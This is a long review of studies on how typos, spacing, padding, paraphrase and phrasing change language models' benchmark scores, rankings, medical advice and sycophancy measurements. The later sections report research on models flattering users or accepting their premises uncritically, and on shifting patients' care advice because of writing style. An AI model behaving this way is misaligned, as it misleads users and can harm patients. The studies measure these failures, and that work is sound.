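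The length of a task doesn't reliably predict how much spelling errors will lower a model's score. A longer task does give an early misreading more chances to affect the answer. If a model misunderstands who bought the apples in a word problem, every later step may be wrong, which fits Zhao and colleagues' results in mathematics. But in Hu and colleagues' test, neighbouring-key errors lowered scores by 4.2 points on GSM8K and by almost as much, 4.1 points, on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that needs no long calculation. Scores fell by only 1.5 points on HumanEval, where the model has to write a program. HumanEval's prompts usually include examples of the program's inputs and outputs, which may make up for a misspelled description.

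Longer reasoning can also help a model recover from spelling errors. When Hu and colleagues let models reason before answering, nearly all the performance loss from keyboard errors disappeared. A model that writes out its reasoning can restate the question with the correct words and continue from there.

A model can't correct every error from context. If someone types 15 instead of 150 in a word problem, the rest of the question may give no sign of the mistake. MulTypo and the program by Hu and colleagues both leave numbers unchanged. That makes the scoring fair, but the tests then omit some of the most damaging typos people make.

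### When the typo is another word

Deleting one letter from "How did the first planets form?" gives "How did the first plants form?", which is also a sensible question and shows no sign of a typo. As with "ligase" and "lipase", a model that answers the question as typed would lose points even though it made no mistake.

Bayes' rule shows when a model should suspect a typo:

P(intended word | typed word, context) ∝ P(intended word | context) × P(typed word | intended word)

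Suppose "planets" and "plants" are equally likely in the first question, and people who mean "planets" leave out the "e" once in 1,000 times. The odds are then about 1,000 to 1 that someone who typed "plants" meant it. In "Which plants orbit the Sun?", the context might make "planets" 100,000 times as likely as "plants". That would make the odds about 100 to 1 that "plants" was a typo, so a good model should answer about planets.

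A spelling error sometimes makes a model answer incorrectly even when the context makes the intended word obvious. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "The number of days in a week is" to "The number of days in a weak is", and 6 of the 14 models they tested no longer chose the right answer. The models' tokenizers store both "week" and "weak" as whole tokens, so splitting the word into smaller pieces can't explain the failures. These were small models without instruction tuning, and a current chat model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

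*Combining Trigram-based and Feature-based Methods for Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction* cites an estimate that up to 15% of simple typos produce another valid word. Among the spelling errors people actually make, which include confusing "peace" with "piece", the share ranges from 25% to over 50%. A basic spellchecker flags only strings that aren't words, so errors that produce valid words probably make up an even larger share of those left in a checked message.

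People usually type Japanese by spelling out the sound of a word in Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese characters. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, give the example of "sanka", which can become the word for "participation" or "oxidation". If the typist swaps the last two letters, the software produces a meaningless string. They tested eleven models on 384 multiple-choice questions and found that swapped and replaced keys consistently lowered accuracy, while choosing the wrong word with the same sound had little effect. However, the wrong words came from a predefined list, so this part of the test may have been too mild to show much harm.

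Hu and colleagues checked how much of the loss came from spelling errors that changed a question's meaning. They had an LLM judge identify the questions whose meaning had not changed, and recalculated the losses using only those. The loss from neighbouring-key errors fell from 5.0% to 4.6%, and the loss from random letters fell from 5.9% to 5.3%. If the judge was right, changes in meaning accounted for only about a tenth of the loss in that test.

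## Brittlebench: how much of a score depends on the prompt

Studies of rewording and studies of typos have mostly used different models and questions, so their results don't show which kind of change does more harm. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, first posted in March 2026 and revised in October) compares typos, padding, added context and paraphrases on the same models. It also estimates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt and how much from differences in question difficulty.

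### Fifteen changes to the same questions

The main test uses six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA. The models are Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, and six open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each question has fifteen variants, in four groups:

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, split words, merged words, deleted common words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces |
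| Padding | Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at both ends of the prompt |
| Added context | A persona, an emotional phrase, an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrase | Different vocabulary, different sentence structure, free rewording |

Some of these edits are severe. The default typo setting alters each word with 50% probability, while the lightest setting in Zhao and colleagues' test added one typo for every ten words.

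Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether the four riskiest changes (typos, deleted words, merged words and split words) preserved the meaning of the questions. GPT-5 flagged lost or changed crucial information in five of 2,400 altered questions (0.2%).

Three human experts judged a smaller sample and agreed with one another 89% of the time. Each disagreement means that at least one expert thought the edit had damaged the question, so the experts must have reported damage in several percent of their verdicts, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5. GPT-5 may be better than people at reading garbled text, but it may also have missed real damage, in which case some of the measured losses could come from questions that no longer had a clear answer.

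### Separating hard questions from unstable ones

To separate the two sources of variation, Romanou and colleagues record each result as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. They then split the variance of all the results into two parts:

total variance = variance of the item averages + average variance within items

An item's average is the share of variants under which the model gets it right. The first part of the sum is large when some items are much harder than others, and the second is large when the model's result on the same item changes from one variant to another.

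A small example has four items and four variants:

| Item | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Item average | Variance within item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | | |

The item averages have a variance of 0.156, and the average variance within items is 0.375 / 4, or 0.094. These add up to the total variance of 0.25. Variants therefore account for 0.094 / 0.25, or 37.5%, of the total variance, even though every variant scores exactly 50%.

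Switching from variant 1 to variant 4 changes the result on half the items, but one gain cancels one loss, so a tester who compared only the four scores would conclude that wording made no difference. The same cancelling explains how Hua and colleagues found stable averages even though 27% of questions changed result under at least one template. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) argues that such sensitivity often comes from particular combinations of template and question. If so, reporting only a model's best and worst templates hides most of it.

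In Brittlebench, variants accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and for more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. This share also depends on how accurate the model is, so it doesn't mean that half of a model's score depends on the prompt. Suppose two models each have ten items out of 100 that they get right under only half the variants, so rewording a question is equally likely to change either model's result. The first model always gets the other 90 items right. It scores 95% on average, and variants account for 53% of its variance. The second always gets 45 of the other items right and 45 wrong. It scores 50% on average, and variants account for only 10% of its variance.

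The agreement figures from Hua and colleagues allow a rough comparison. For twelve templates, the variance share equals 11/12 of one minus Fleiss' kappa, so their overall kappa of 0.81 gives about 17%, and the 0.67 for GPQA gives about 30%. People marked the replies behind those figures, and the templates had no typos or padding. Romanou and colleagues point out that a harsher set of changes raises the share for any model. Their figures can therefore be used to rank models tested on the same fifteen changes, but can't be compared directly with figures from other tests.

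Variants accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, but differences in difficulty dominated on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have become similarly good at MMLU and GPQA and now differ mainly in robustness. Guessing could explain the GPQA result just as well, since the benchmark's graduate-level questions are hard enough to make an 8-billion-parameter model guess often. If a model guessed afresh under every variant, its average on each item would be close to 25%, and nearly all the variance would come from the variants.

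### What each kind of change cost

The October version reports the following losses, in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks. The prompts for the open-weight models contained no worked examples.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
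| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the loss from the worst variant in its group. This makes paraphrases look less harmful by comparison, because the word-level group has six variants and the paraphrase group only three, and the worst of six is usually worse than the worst of three. The March version gives average losses for the same baseline scores. For Claude, the contrast holds: word-level changes lowered the score by 3.2 points on average and paraphrases by 0.1. For GPT-5, it almost disappears, with average losses of 5.5 points for word-level changes and 5.0 for paraphrases.

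The figures are also imprecise. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the word-level loss ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. These intervals overlap, so the table doesn't show that Claude handles typos better than GPT-5.

Worst-case scores tend to drop as a tester adds rewordings. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models in *The Wording Effect*, with an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B solved 94.8% of GSM8K problems in their original wording, but only 38.0% under every wording. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving a problem each time would solve only about a third of problems under the original wording and all 20 rewordings. A model can therefore have a very low worst-case score despite high accuracy under each separate wording. The paper also found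 that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, partly because a model that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points.

### The 21-point loss from quotation marks

The largest loss in the table came from adding quotation marks around the prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell by about half, from 43.5% to 21.9%. This 21.6-point drop is probably the source of the paper's claim that average performance can fall by about 21%. Qwen3-8B lost even more, 27.3 points, when its prompts included worked examples.

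Quotation marks probably didn't make these models so much worse at answering. In the March version, the same padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 2.6 points. That version used log-likelihood scoring for the open-weight models, which always selects one of the options. In the October version, Llama's accuracy with worked examples and quotation marks was 10.7%, well below the 20 to 25% that guessing would give. A model that always chooses an option is unlikely to score that low. The score is easier to explain if Llama wrote out its replies and many contained no answer that the scoring program recognised.

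The results on the unaltered prompts support the same conclusion. Without worked examples, Qwen3-32B scored 54.8% on them in March and 81.5% in October. A change in the test set-up evidently moved the score by about 27 points, far more than any typo did.

Scoring may have affected the tests with written answers too. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B solved 65% of the problems with the original prompts and 20% with padding. Even the 65% is suspiciously low, because the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 96% on a sample of the same benchmark in La Rosa's test.

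On the programming benchmark HumanEval, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. According to the paper, the scores fell because the models copied the damaged words into their programs, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which can't run. These are real failures, but they don't show that the models misunderstood the task. Hu and colleagues, who used milder keyboard errors, found a loss of only 1.5 points on the same benchmark.

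### Why the paraphrases did so little harm

GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and several open-weight models scored slightly higher on them than on the original questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust to rewording, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them in more standard language. Text written by one model may also be easier for another to process. People's own rewordings are likely to be less tidy, so they could lower scores more than GPT-4o's paraphrases do.

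GPT-5 is the exception, and its scores fall into two groups. It scored between 73.2% and 74.8% with the original prompts and the three kinds of padding, but between 68.3% and 70.0% with a persona, an emotional phrase or any of the four kinds of paraphrase. Six such different edits seem unlikely to lower the score by about the same amount, so something else may have differed between the two sets of runs, such as the date or a setting. Running the original prompts again alongside the paraphrases would have tested this.

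GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which saves money but isn't how most people would use it for hard questions. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe its results as a lower bound on its performance.

### When rankings change

For each benchmark, Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models before and after each change. A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. These rankings did not include Claude or GPT-5.

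How much the order changed depended on the edit. These are the average Spearman correlations with the original ranking, where 1 means the same order:

| Change | Without worked examples | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks as padding | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Quotation marks as padding | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Typos | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Free rewording | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.91 | 0.96 |

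With six models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94. Typos in prompts with worked examples therefore caused less than one such swap per benchmark on average. Line breaks changed the ranking much more. Even three swaps (first with second, third with fourth, and fifth with sixth) would only lower the correlation to 0.83. The reported correlations were already in the March version, so they come from log-likelihood scoring, which can reorder models even when the answers they would write stay the same.

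The 63% includes every change of order, even swaps between models that were practically tied. In March, for instance, Qwen3-4B averaged 55.96% with worked examples and Qwen3-8B averaged 55.97%. Almost any edit, or chance alone, could reverse the order of two models that close.

*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector work, shows the same effect with 15 models. Changing the prompt moved a typical model's overall score by 0.034, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Some models in the middle of the ranking moved several places because their scores were close, but the strong models stayed clearly ahead of the weak ones.

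Typos can change the ranking of models that aren't tied, because some models handle typos much better than others. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), models had to identify the purpose of a user's request. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy with correct spelling, at 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points with typos, while Qwen2.5-7B lost only 1.3. A model that started up to ten points behind Qwen2-7B and lost only 1.3 points would overtake it. The test used only one random set of typos, so another set might give different losses. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) also found uneven losses from typos among three models, on a small sample of legal questions.

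### More errors and more reasoning

Romanou and colleagues also varied the number of errors in prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added typos. Extra spaces and line breaks had small, irregular effects. The first few added quotation marks had little effect, but adding more caused sharp drops.

Combining two kinds of change usually lowered scores more than either alone. On MMLU, some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%. The order also mattered, because splitting words and then adding typos produces different text from doing the reverse. Real messages often contain several kinds of error at once, so testing one change at a time may understate how much scores drop on the messiest prompts.

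Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced the effect of errors in the prompt. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on prompts with typos, deleted words or extra spaces. Its accuracy fell by 2.8 points (from 92.0% to 89.2%) when it answered directly, and by 2.4 points (from 93.0% to 90.6%) when it reasoned first. These figures exclude questions where the scoring program couldn't extract an answer, so they don't count any extraction failures that the errors caused.

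GPT-5 also rated Claude's reasoning out of 100, and its ratings averaged about 2 points lower on the altered prompts. Higher-rated reasoning led to correct answers more often. Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning protects a model only when the errors haven't damaged the reasoning. However, GPT-5 saw the correct answer while rating, so it may have given higher marks to reasoning that led towards it, which could explain part of the link between quality and accuracy.

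Other tests give conflicting results on whether reasoning reduces the harm from spelling errors. Hu and colleagues found that it removed nearly all the loss from keyboard errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 lost more with reasoning than without it. Keyboard errors in 10% of the words lowered its score by 9.3 points with reasoning switched off and 14.7 with reasoning effort set to high. For swapped letters, the losses were 5.0 and 8.7 points.

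Two things weaken that result. Each average covers only 400 questions, 100 from each of four benchmarks, so the gap of 5.4 points probably has a standard error of 2 or 3 points. Zhu and colleagues also report that the failures on GSM8K mainly involved numbers, which suggests that some edits changed the numbers in the problems and therefore the correct answers. GPT-5.4's largest loss from swapped letters was on GSM8K, where it lost 23 points with high reasoning.

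### One run per prompt

Brittlebench ran each variant once, so its variance split counts random changes between runs as sensitivity to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Log-likelihood scoring leaves little room for chance, but both commercial models generated their answers, which can vary between runs of the same prompt.

How much this matters depends on the task. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested models on building websites at temperature zero. Across two runs that should have been identical, 11.5% of tasks switched between pass and fail. With that much noise, about 23% of the variance in the results of a model that scored 50% would appear to come from the prompt, even if wording had no effect. A model that only has to reply with one letter should vary less, because building a website takes many steps.

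In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of change on 150 tasks in which a model must call the right software function. They ran the original prompts ten times at temperature zero and four slightly altered versions five times each. The average scores barely changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, scored between 80% and 82% with every version.

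Individual results changed more. Gemini's results differed between two versions of the prompt in 2.7 to 4.4% of attempts, and between two runs of the same prompt in about 1.2%. Wording therefore had an effect, but perhaps a third of the changes would have happened even if the prompt had stayed the same. For Llama 3.3 70B, both rates were about 1%, so these small edits had no visible effect beyond chance. Llama 3.1 8B gave the most consistent results of the three on identical prompts, and nearly all its changes came from the wording.

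Whether the prompt or sampling causes more variation can also depend on the benchmark. *p1* (2026) tested different system prompts and sampled several replies to each. The choice of system prompt caused more variation than sampling on IFBench, a test of following instructions, but less on AIME, a competition mathematics test. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), which covers product recommendations, rewording the prompt caused more variation than rerunning it unchanged.

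### Tests of newer models

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both date from 2025. Researchers have since tested several newer models, besides GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on particular kinds of change. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tests eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by introducing a disturbance partway through a long scientific task. It averages three runs of each condition, which reduces noise.

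*AlienBench* (2026) tested four models from autumn 2026 by asking them to imagine a creature from another planet and scoring how unusual its structure was. It used the original prompt and five rewordings:

| Prompt | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.26 | 3.07 | 2.16 | 3.20 |
| A | 6.57 | 4.10 | 3.43 | 5.40 |
| B | 3.80 | 2.53 | 2.00 | 3.80 |
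| C | 4.50 | 5.07 | 2.27 | 5.07 |
| D | 3.97 | 2.13 | 2.97 | 4.10 |
| E | 3.93 | 4.27 | 1.80 | 4.13 |

Claude Opus 5.5 came first with the original prompt, but GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.8 Flash came first or tied for first with four of the five rewordings. Each model wrote only ten replies to each rewording, so chance may explain some of these changes. Chance is less likely to explain why all four models scored at least a point higher with version A. That version asked for an "organism" on "a planet other than Earth", and the explicit contrast with Earth may have prompted stranger creatures.

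## Effects on medical advice and on tests of model behaviour

A tester with an answer key can see when a typo turns a right answer into a wrong one, but advice seldom has an answer key. A model might tell one patient to see a doctor and tell another, who described the same symptoms with more spelling errors, to rest at home. Each reply may look sensible on its own. The tester has to compare them to see that the spelling made a difference, and someone still has to judge which reply was better.

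### Typos, spacing and tone in patients' messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, made this comparison for GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med. They used 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out conditions tied to one sex, such as ovarian cancer, so a patient's gender shouldn't affect the advice.

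The researchers altered each message in nine ways. Five followed fixed rules: adding typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, and changing the text to all lower case or all capitals. For the other four, Llama-3-8B rewrote the message to swap the patient's gender, remove references to it, make the wording uncertain or make the language more dramatic. Several of the nine imitate particular groups of patients. For example, typos and extra spaces represent people with limited English or little experience with computers, and uncertain wording represents people with health anxiety.

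Each model answered every version three times at a temperature of 0.7. Llama-3-8B then read the replies and recorded whether they advised the patient to manage at home, to come in for a visit, and to have a lab test or use some other medical resource. Replies at that temperature vary anyway, so the researchers also compared repeated answers to the unaltered messages and reported only the change beyond that noise floor. For the advice on managing at home, the results in percentage points were:

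| Alteration | Advice changed in either direction | Advice changed to managing at home | Advice wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
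| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only the messages for which the researchers had a clinician's answer, so its figures can be higher than those in the column before it.

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9% increase in suggestions to manage at home for all nine alterations. In the paper, that range refers to changes in either direction. The shift towards home care was smaller, and for typos it was 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. Typos clearly made the advice less consistent, but the evidence that they led to less care is weaker, the strongest being a small rise in wrong advice to stay at home. Writing in lower case, which removes no letters, had a larger effect in that direction.

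Gourabathina and colleagues report that overall accuracy on these messages did not change, even though some kinds of error became more common. Gains on some messages can offset losses on others, as they did in the tests of rewording, but here the errors have different consequences. An unnecessary appointment wastes time and money, while a patient with a serious condition who stays at home may come to harm. Testers therefore have to count the two kinds of error separately.

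The rule-based alterations are the cleanest evidence because they leave the patient's words in place. The dramatic versions were on average 10 to 15% longer than the originals, so Llama-3-8B had added text. A doctor might also respond differently to a patient who sounds unsure about a symptom. The researchers checked the rewrites and the recorded answers by hand, but a small model still did most of the marking. If a reply mirrors the patient's dramatic tone, the small model could mark the same advice differently.

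### Differences between men and women

When the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. With most of the alterations, women were also more likely than men to lose a recommendation for a clinic visit. For advice on managing at home, several alterations changed the models' answers more often for men, but the models were still more likely to wrongly tell women to stay at home.

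The men and women in the data had asked about different problems, so except where the researchers swapped the gender, part of the gap could come from the problems instead of the patients' gender. The researchers also removed all gender markers and had each model guess whether the writer was a man or a woman. Gaps appeared between these guessed groups too, which suggests that a model can react to a style or topic it associates with one gender. The researchers only imitated the other patient groups, so the study measures how typos change the advice but not how people with limited English fare when they write to a model themselves.

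In a second test, the models had to name the disease in 1,333 cases, most of them from medical exam questions. The researchers presented each case in four ways, including a full written description and a conversation with a simulated patient. They applied seven of the alterations, leaving out uncertain and dramatic language. Accuracy fell every time, by between 5.2 and 9.1 points. The average loss was almost the same in a conversation of several turns (7.6 points) as with the full description (7.5 points), although Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that conversation amplifies the problem.

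The losses are also surprisingly similar for such different edits. Capital letters, extra spaces and a swapped gender each lowered scores by about 8 points with the full description. As with GPT-5's scores in Brittlebench, the original and altered runs may have differed in something other than the edits.

Checking whether doctors would also change their advice is one way to decide whether a model's change is a mistake. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior author, told MIT News that in follow-up work the same alterations did not affect clinicians' accuracy. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also compares clinicians' treatment choices with models'. It warns that some changes of form may hide or play down clinical information, which could justify a different decision.

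### A healthcare test that didn't measure advice

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports tests of GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a multiple-choice medical benchmark. One condition replaced medical terms with synonyms, and another changed the sentence structure. The results are much milder than the paper's warnings that minor changes of phrasing can alter clinical advice and that models "often break down" when sentences are reordered.

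The share of valid replies started at 98 to 99% for all five models. It fell by 2.4 to 3.2 points with the synonyms and by 4.6 to 5.8 points with the new sentence structure. With 100 questions, a rate of 95% has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could explain the smaller losses in any single model, although the share fell for all five. The paper calls these figures accuracy in its conclusion but defines them in its methods section as the proportion of valid responses. Percentages such as 99.23% also can't be shares of 100 single replies, so the exact measure is unclear.

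The study also compared the replies with reference answers using BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are. These scores fell by 2 to 5 points. Alkaeed acknowledges that such measures can miss a negation. "Give the drug" and "Do not give the drug" share most of their words but are opposite instructions, and following the wrong one could kill a patient.

It is also hard to interpret the instruction-following scores of two of the medical models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, because models of this type fill in or classify text and don't normally write replies. Some of the replacements were not synonyms. In the paper's own example, "auscultation" (listening to the sounds of the body) became "stethoscope". The study is therefore weak evidence about treatment advice, and its figures don't contradict the larger effects that Gourabathina and colleagues found.

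### Asking a question or stating an opinion

Wording can also affect advice by revealing what the user hopes to hear. This makes it difficult to test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Changing "Is al dente pasta better than soft pasta?" to "Al dente pasta is better than soft pasta" changes the grammar but also reveals the user's opinion.

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect in *Ask Don't Tell*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, started with 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree. They rewrote each question as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that ..."), a conviction ("I am convinced that ..."), a belief attributed to "the user" and a conviction attributed to "the user". Each of these five had a positive and a negative form, so every question had ten other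 versions.

GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts ten times each. Two LLM judges rated every reply from 0 to 3 on five signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and avoiding disagreement, for a maximum of 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero, which according to the paper was 24 percentage points below replies to the other forms.

The researchers estimated the effect of each form with an ordered logistic model, which gives every form a coefficient β. Moving from form a to form b multiplies the odds that a reply scores above any given level by

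exp(β_b − β_a)

For questions β was −2.93 and for plain statements −0.14, so the factor is exp(2.79), or about 16. The other coefficients give much smaller factors:

| Change in the user's message | Odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Question to plain statement | × 16 |
| Plain statement to belief | × 2.4 |
| Belief to conviction | × 1.1 |
| "The user" to "I" | × 1.2 |

Questions score low partly because of the definition used. The judges' list of signs included excessive agreement and alignment with the user's preferences, and a model can't agree with an opinion that nobody has expressed. The factor of 16 therefore doesn't mean that phrasing a prompt as a question makes a model more honest.

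A second experiment better separates the effect of form from that of content. The researchers instructed a model to restate the user's claim as a question before answering. This reduced the odds of a higher score by a factor of 2.6, even though the user's original sentence, including the opinion, was still in the prompt. An instruction to answer "without being sycophantic" reduced the odds by a factor of 1.9. When another model rewrote the claim and passed on only the question, the odds fell by a factor of 5.4. Hiding the opinion therefore helped most, but turning the claim into a question helped even when the opinion remained visible. The instruction to restate may work by suggesting that the claim is open to doubt.

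The sycophancy scores depend heavily on which model grades the replies. For the same replies, the odds of a higher score were about 4 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as with GPT-5. This difference was larger than the effect of wording a prompt as a conviction rather than a plain statement. The median score was only 1 out of 15, so most replies showed little sycophancy. The researchers didn't check whether the rewritten prompts led to more accurate or helpful answers. They caution that automatic rewriting could change what a user meant, particularly in a message about mental health.

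### Relationship advice and the choice of judge

*Sweet Talkers* reached a different conclusion about sentence form. The study used 300 messages about romantic relationships, each written in four forms. In one message, the writer still felt jealous despite a partner's reassurance. Three of the forms ended with "I don't know if I should stop feeling this way", "Should I stop feeling this way?" or "Tell me if I should stop feeling this way". The fourth turned the whole message into a conditional question beginning with "If". Four more versions of each message added the writer's opinion, for example "I think these feelings are valid." GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash answered all 2,400 messages.

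The paper found no systematic effect of grammatical form and concluded that what a user implies matters more. One of its measures was how often a model accepted the user's premise without questioning it. The researchers marked this themselves, and also used Claude 3 Haiku as their main automatic judge for it. For the versions without an added opinion, the percentages of replies that accepted the premise were:

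| Form | GPT-5 Mini, people | GPT-5 Mini, Claude | Gemini 3 Flash, people | Gemini 3 Flash, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 87 | 74 | 61 | 49 |
| Conditional question | 56 | 69 | 46 | 44 |
| Question | 51 | 70 | 40 | 56 |
| Command | 76 | 69 | 51 | 53 |

Claude's marks show no pattern common to both models, but in the people's marks, statements led to the most acceptance and questions to the least for both, as in the UK study. The people marked each message together with its reply, so the form of the message may have influenced them. Still, whether there is an effect on this measure depends on which marks a reader trusts.

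The choice of judge model could also change the overall rate of excessive reassurance. People found it in 64% of GPT-5 Mini's replies to the statements, Gemini 3 Flash in 65% and Claude 3 Haiku in 99%.

The versions with an added opinion support the paper's point about implication. "I don't have to stop feeling this way, right?" is phrased as a question, but it states a view and asks for confirmation. Human raters judged that GPT-5 Mini accepted the premise in 78% of replies to this version, compared with 51% for the open question. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 53% and 40%. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which studies endings like "right?" across 106 models, places them between a question and a statement. It also points out that common measures of sycophancy treat zero as the best score, so they can't show that a model has started to contradict users for no good reason.

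The researchers then asked each model "Are you sure?" GPT-5 Mini accepted the premise in 93 to 99% of its second replies for the versions with an opinion and 60 to 81% for those without. Gemini 3 Flash showed no consistent difference. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed most of the effect in GPT-5 Mini.

### Changing the tone but not the judgement

Some differences between replies are appropriate, since a person in distress needs a gentler answer than someone with an idle question. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) therefore measured only whether a model's judgement changed, and did not treat changes in tone as faults.

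The researchers gave nine open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, eight versions of each situation. One version was neutral, and one added an instruction to judge independently. The other six opened with a line expressing confidence, doubt, a wish for reassurance, other people's agreement, distress or an opposing view. Some situations came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers used only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, so they counted siding with the writer as sycophantic. Other situations were doubtful claims about people, which the model could agree or disagree with.

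Like the PromptSensiScore, their sensitivity score is the share of pairs of versions that received different judgements. Eight versions make 28 pairs. If one version receives a different judgement from the other seven, the score is 7/28, or 0.25. The maximum is 16/28, or 0.57, when the judgements split four to four. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 0.23 on the doubtful claims, slightly less than if one version in eight had changed the judgement on every claim. A low score isn't necessarily good, because a model that always sides with the user scores zero.

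To find out whether the effects came from the social cue or from one particular sentence, Huang and colleagues reworded three of the cues in two other ways and tested them on a subset of the situations. The changes in the share of sycophantic replies, in percentage points, were:

| Cue | Doubtful claims, original | Doubtful claims, reworded | Forum posts, original | Forum posts, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
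| Wish for reassurance | +22.4 | +19.8 | +15.3 | +14.2 |
| Distress | −0.8 | +1.4 | +5.2 | +6.1 |
| Instruction to judge independently | −19.6 | −18.2 | −4.2 | −2.9 |

Asking for reassurance had nearly the same effect however the request was worded, so the models were evidently responding to the request itself. Most tests of sentence form don't check whether an effect holds across different wordings. Distress had no clear effect with the doubtful claims.

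Tone and judgement are sometimes hard to tell apart. The study used GPT-4 to judge open-ended advice, and its verdicts matched people's in 86% of the cases that people could classify. The disagreements mostly involved replies that showed sympathy without clearly endorsing the user's view, or that endorsed it and then added a qualification. A change of judgement can also be right when the user supplies new information. *AfriSyCo* (2026) points to a benchmark that scores a model's resistance to misleading pressure separately from its ability to accept a genuine correction. A test that measured only resistance would give a high score to a model that also rejected genuine corrections.

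Panic, confusion or an unusual way of writing can be a symptom, so a model that gives the same medical advice regardless of tone might miss something. A typo in "headache" carries no such information. Tests of medical advice therefore need to treat changes in tone differently from such typos, even though neither changes the stated symptoms.

### A rate of behaviour belongs to a prompt

Researchers often summarise a model's behaviour with one number, such as how often it agrees with a false claim or treats two applicants differently. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) criticises this practice in sycophancy research, where most studies report a single figure for how often the model changes its answer.

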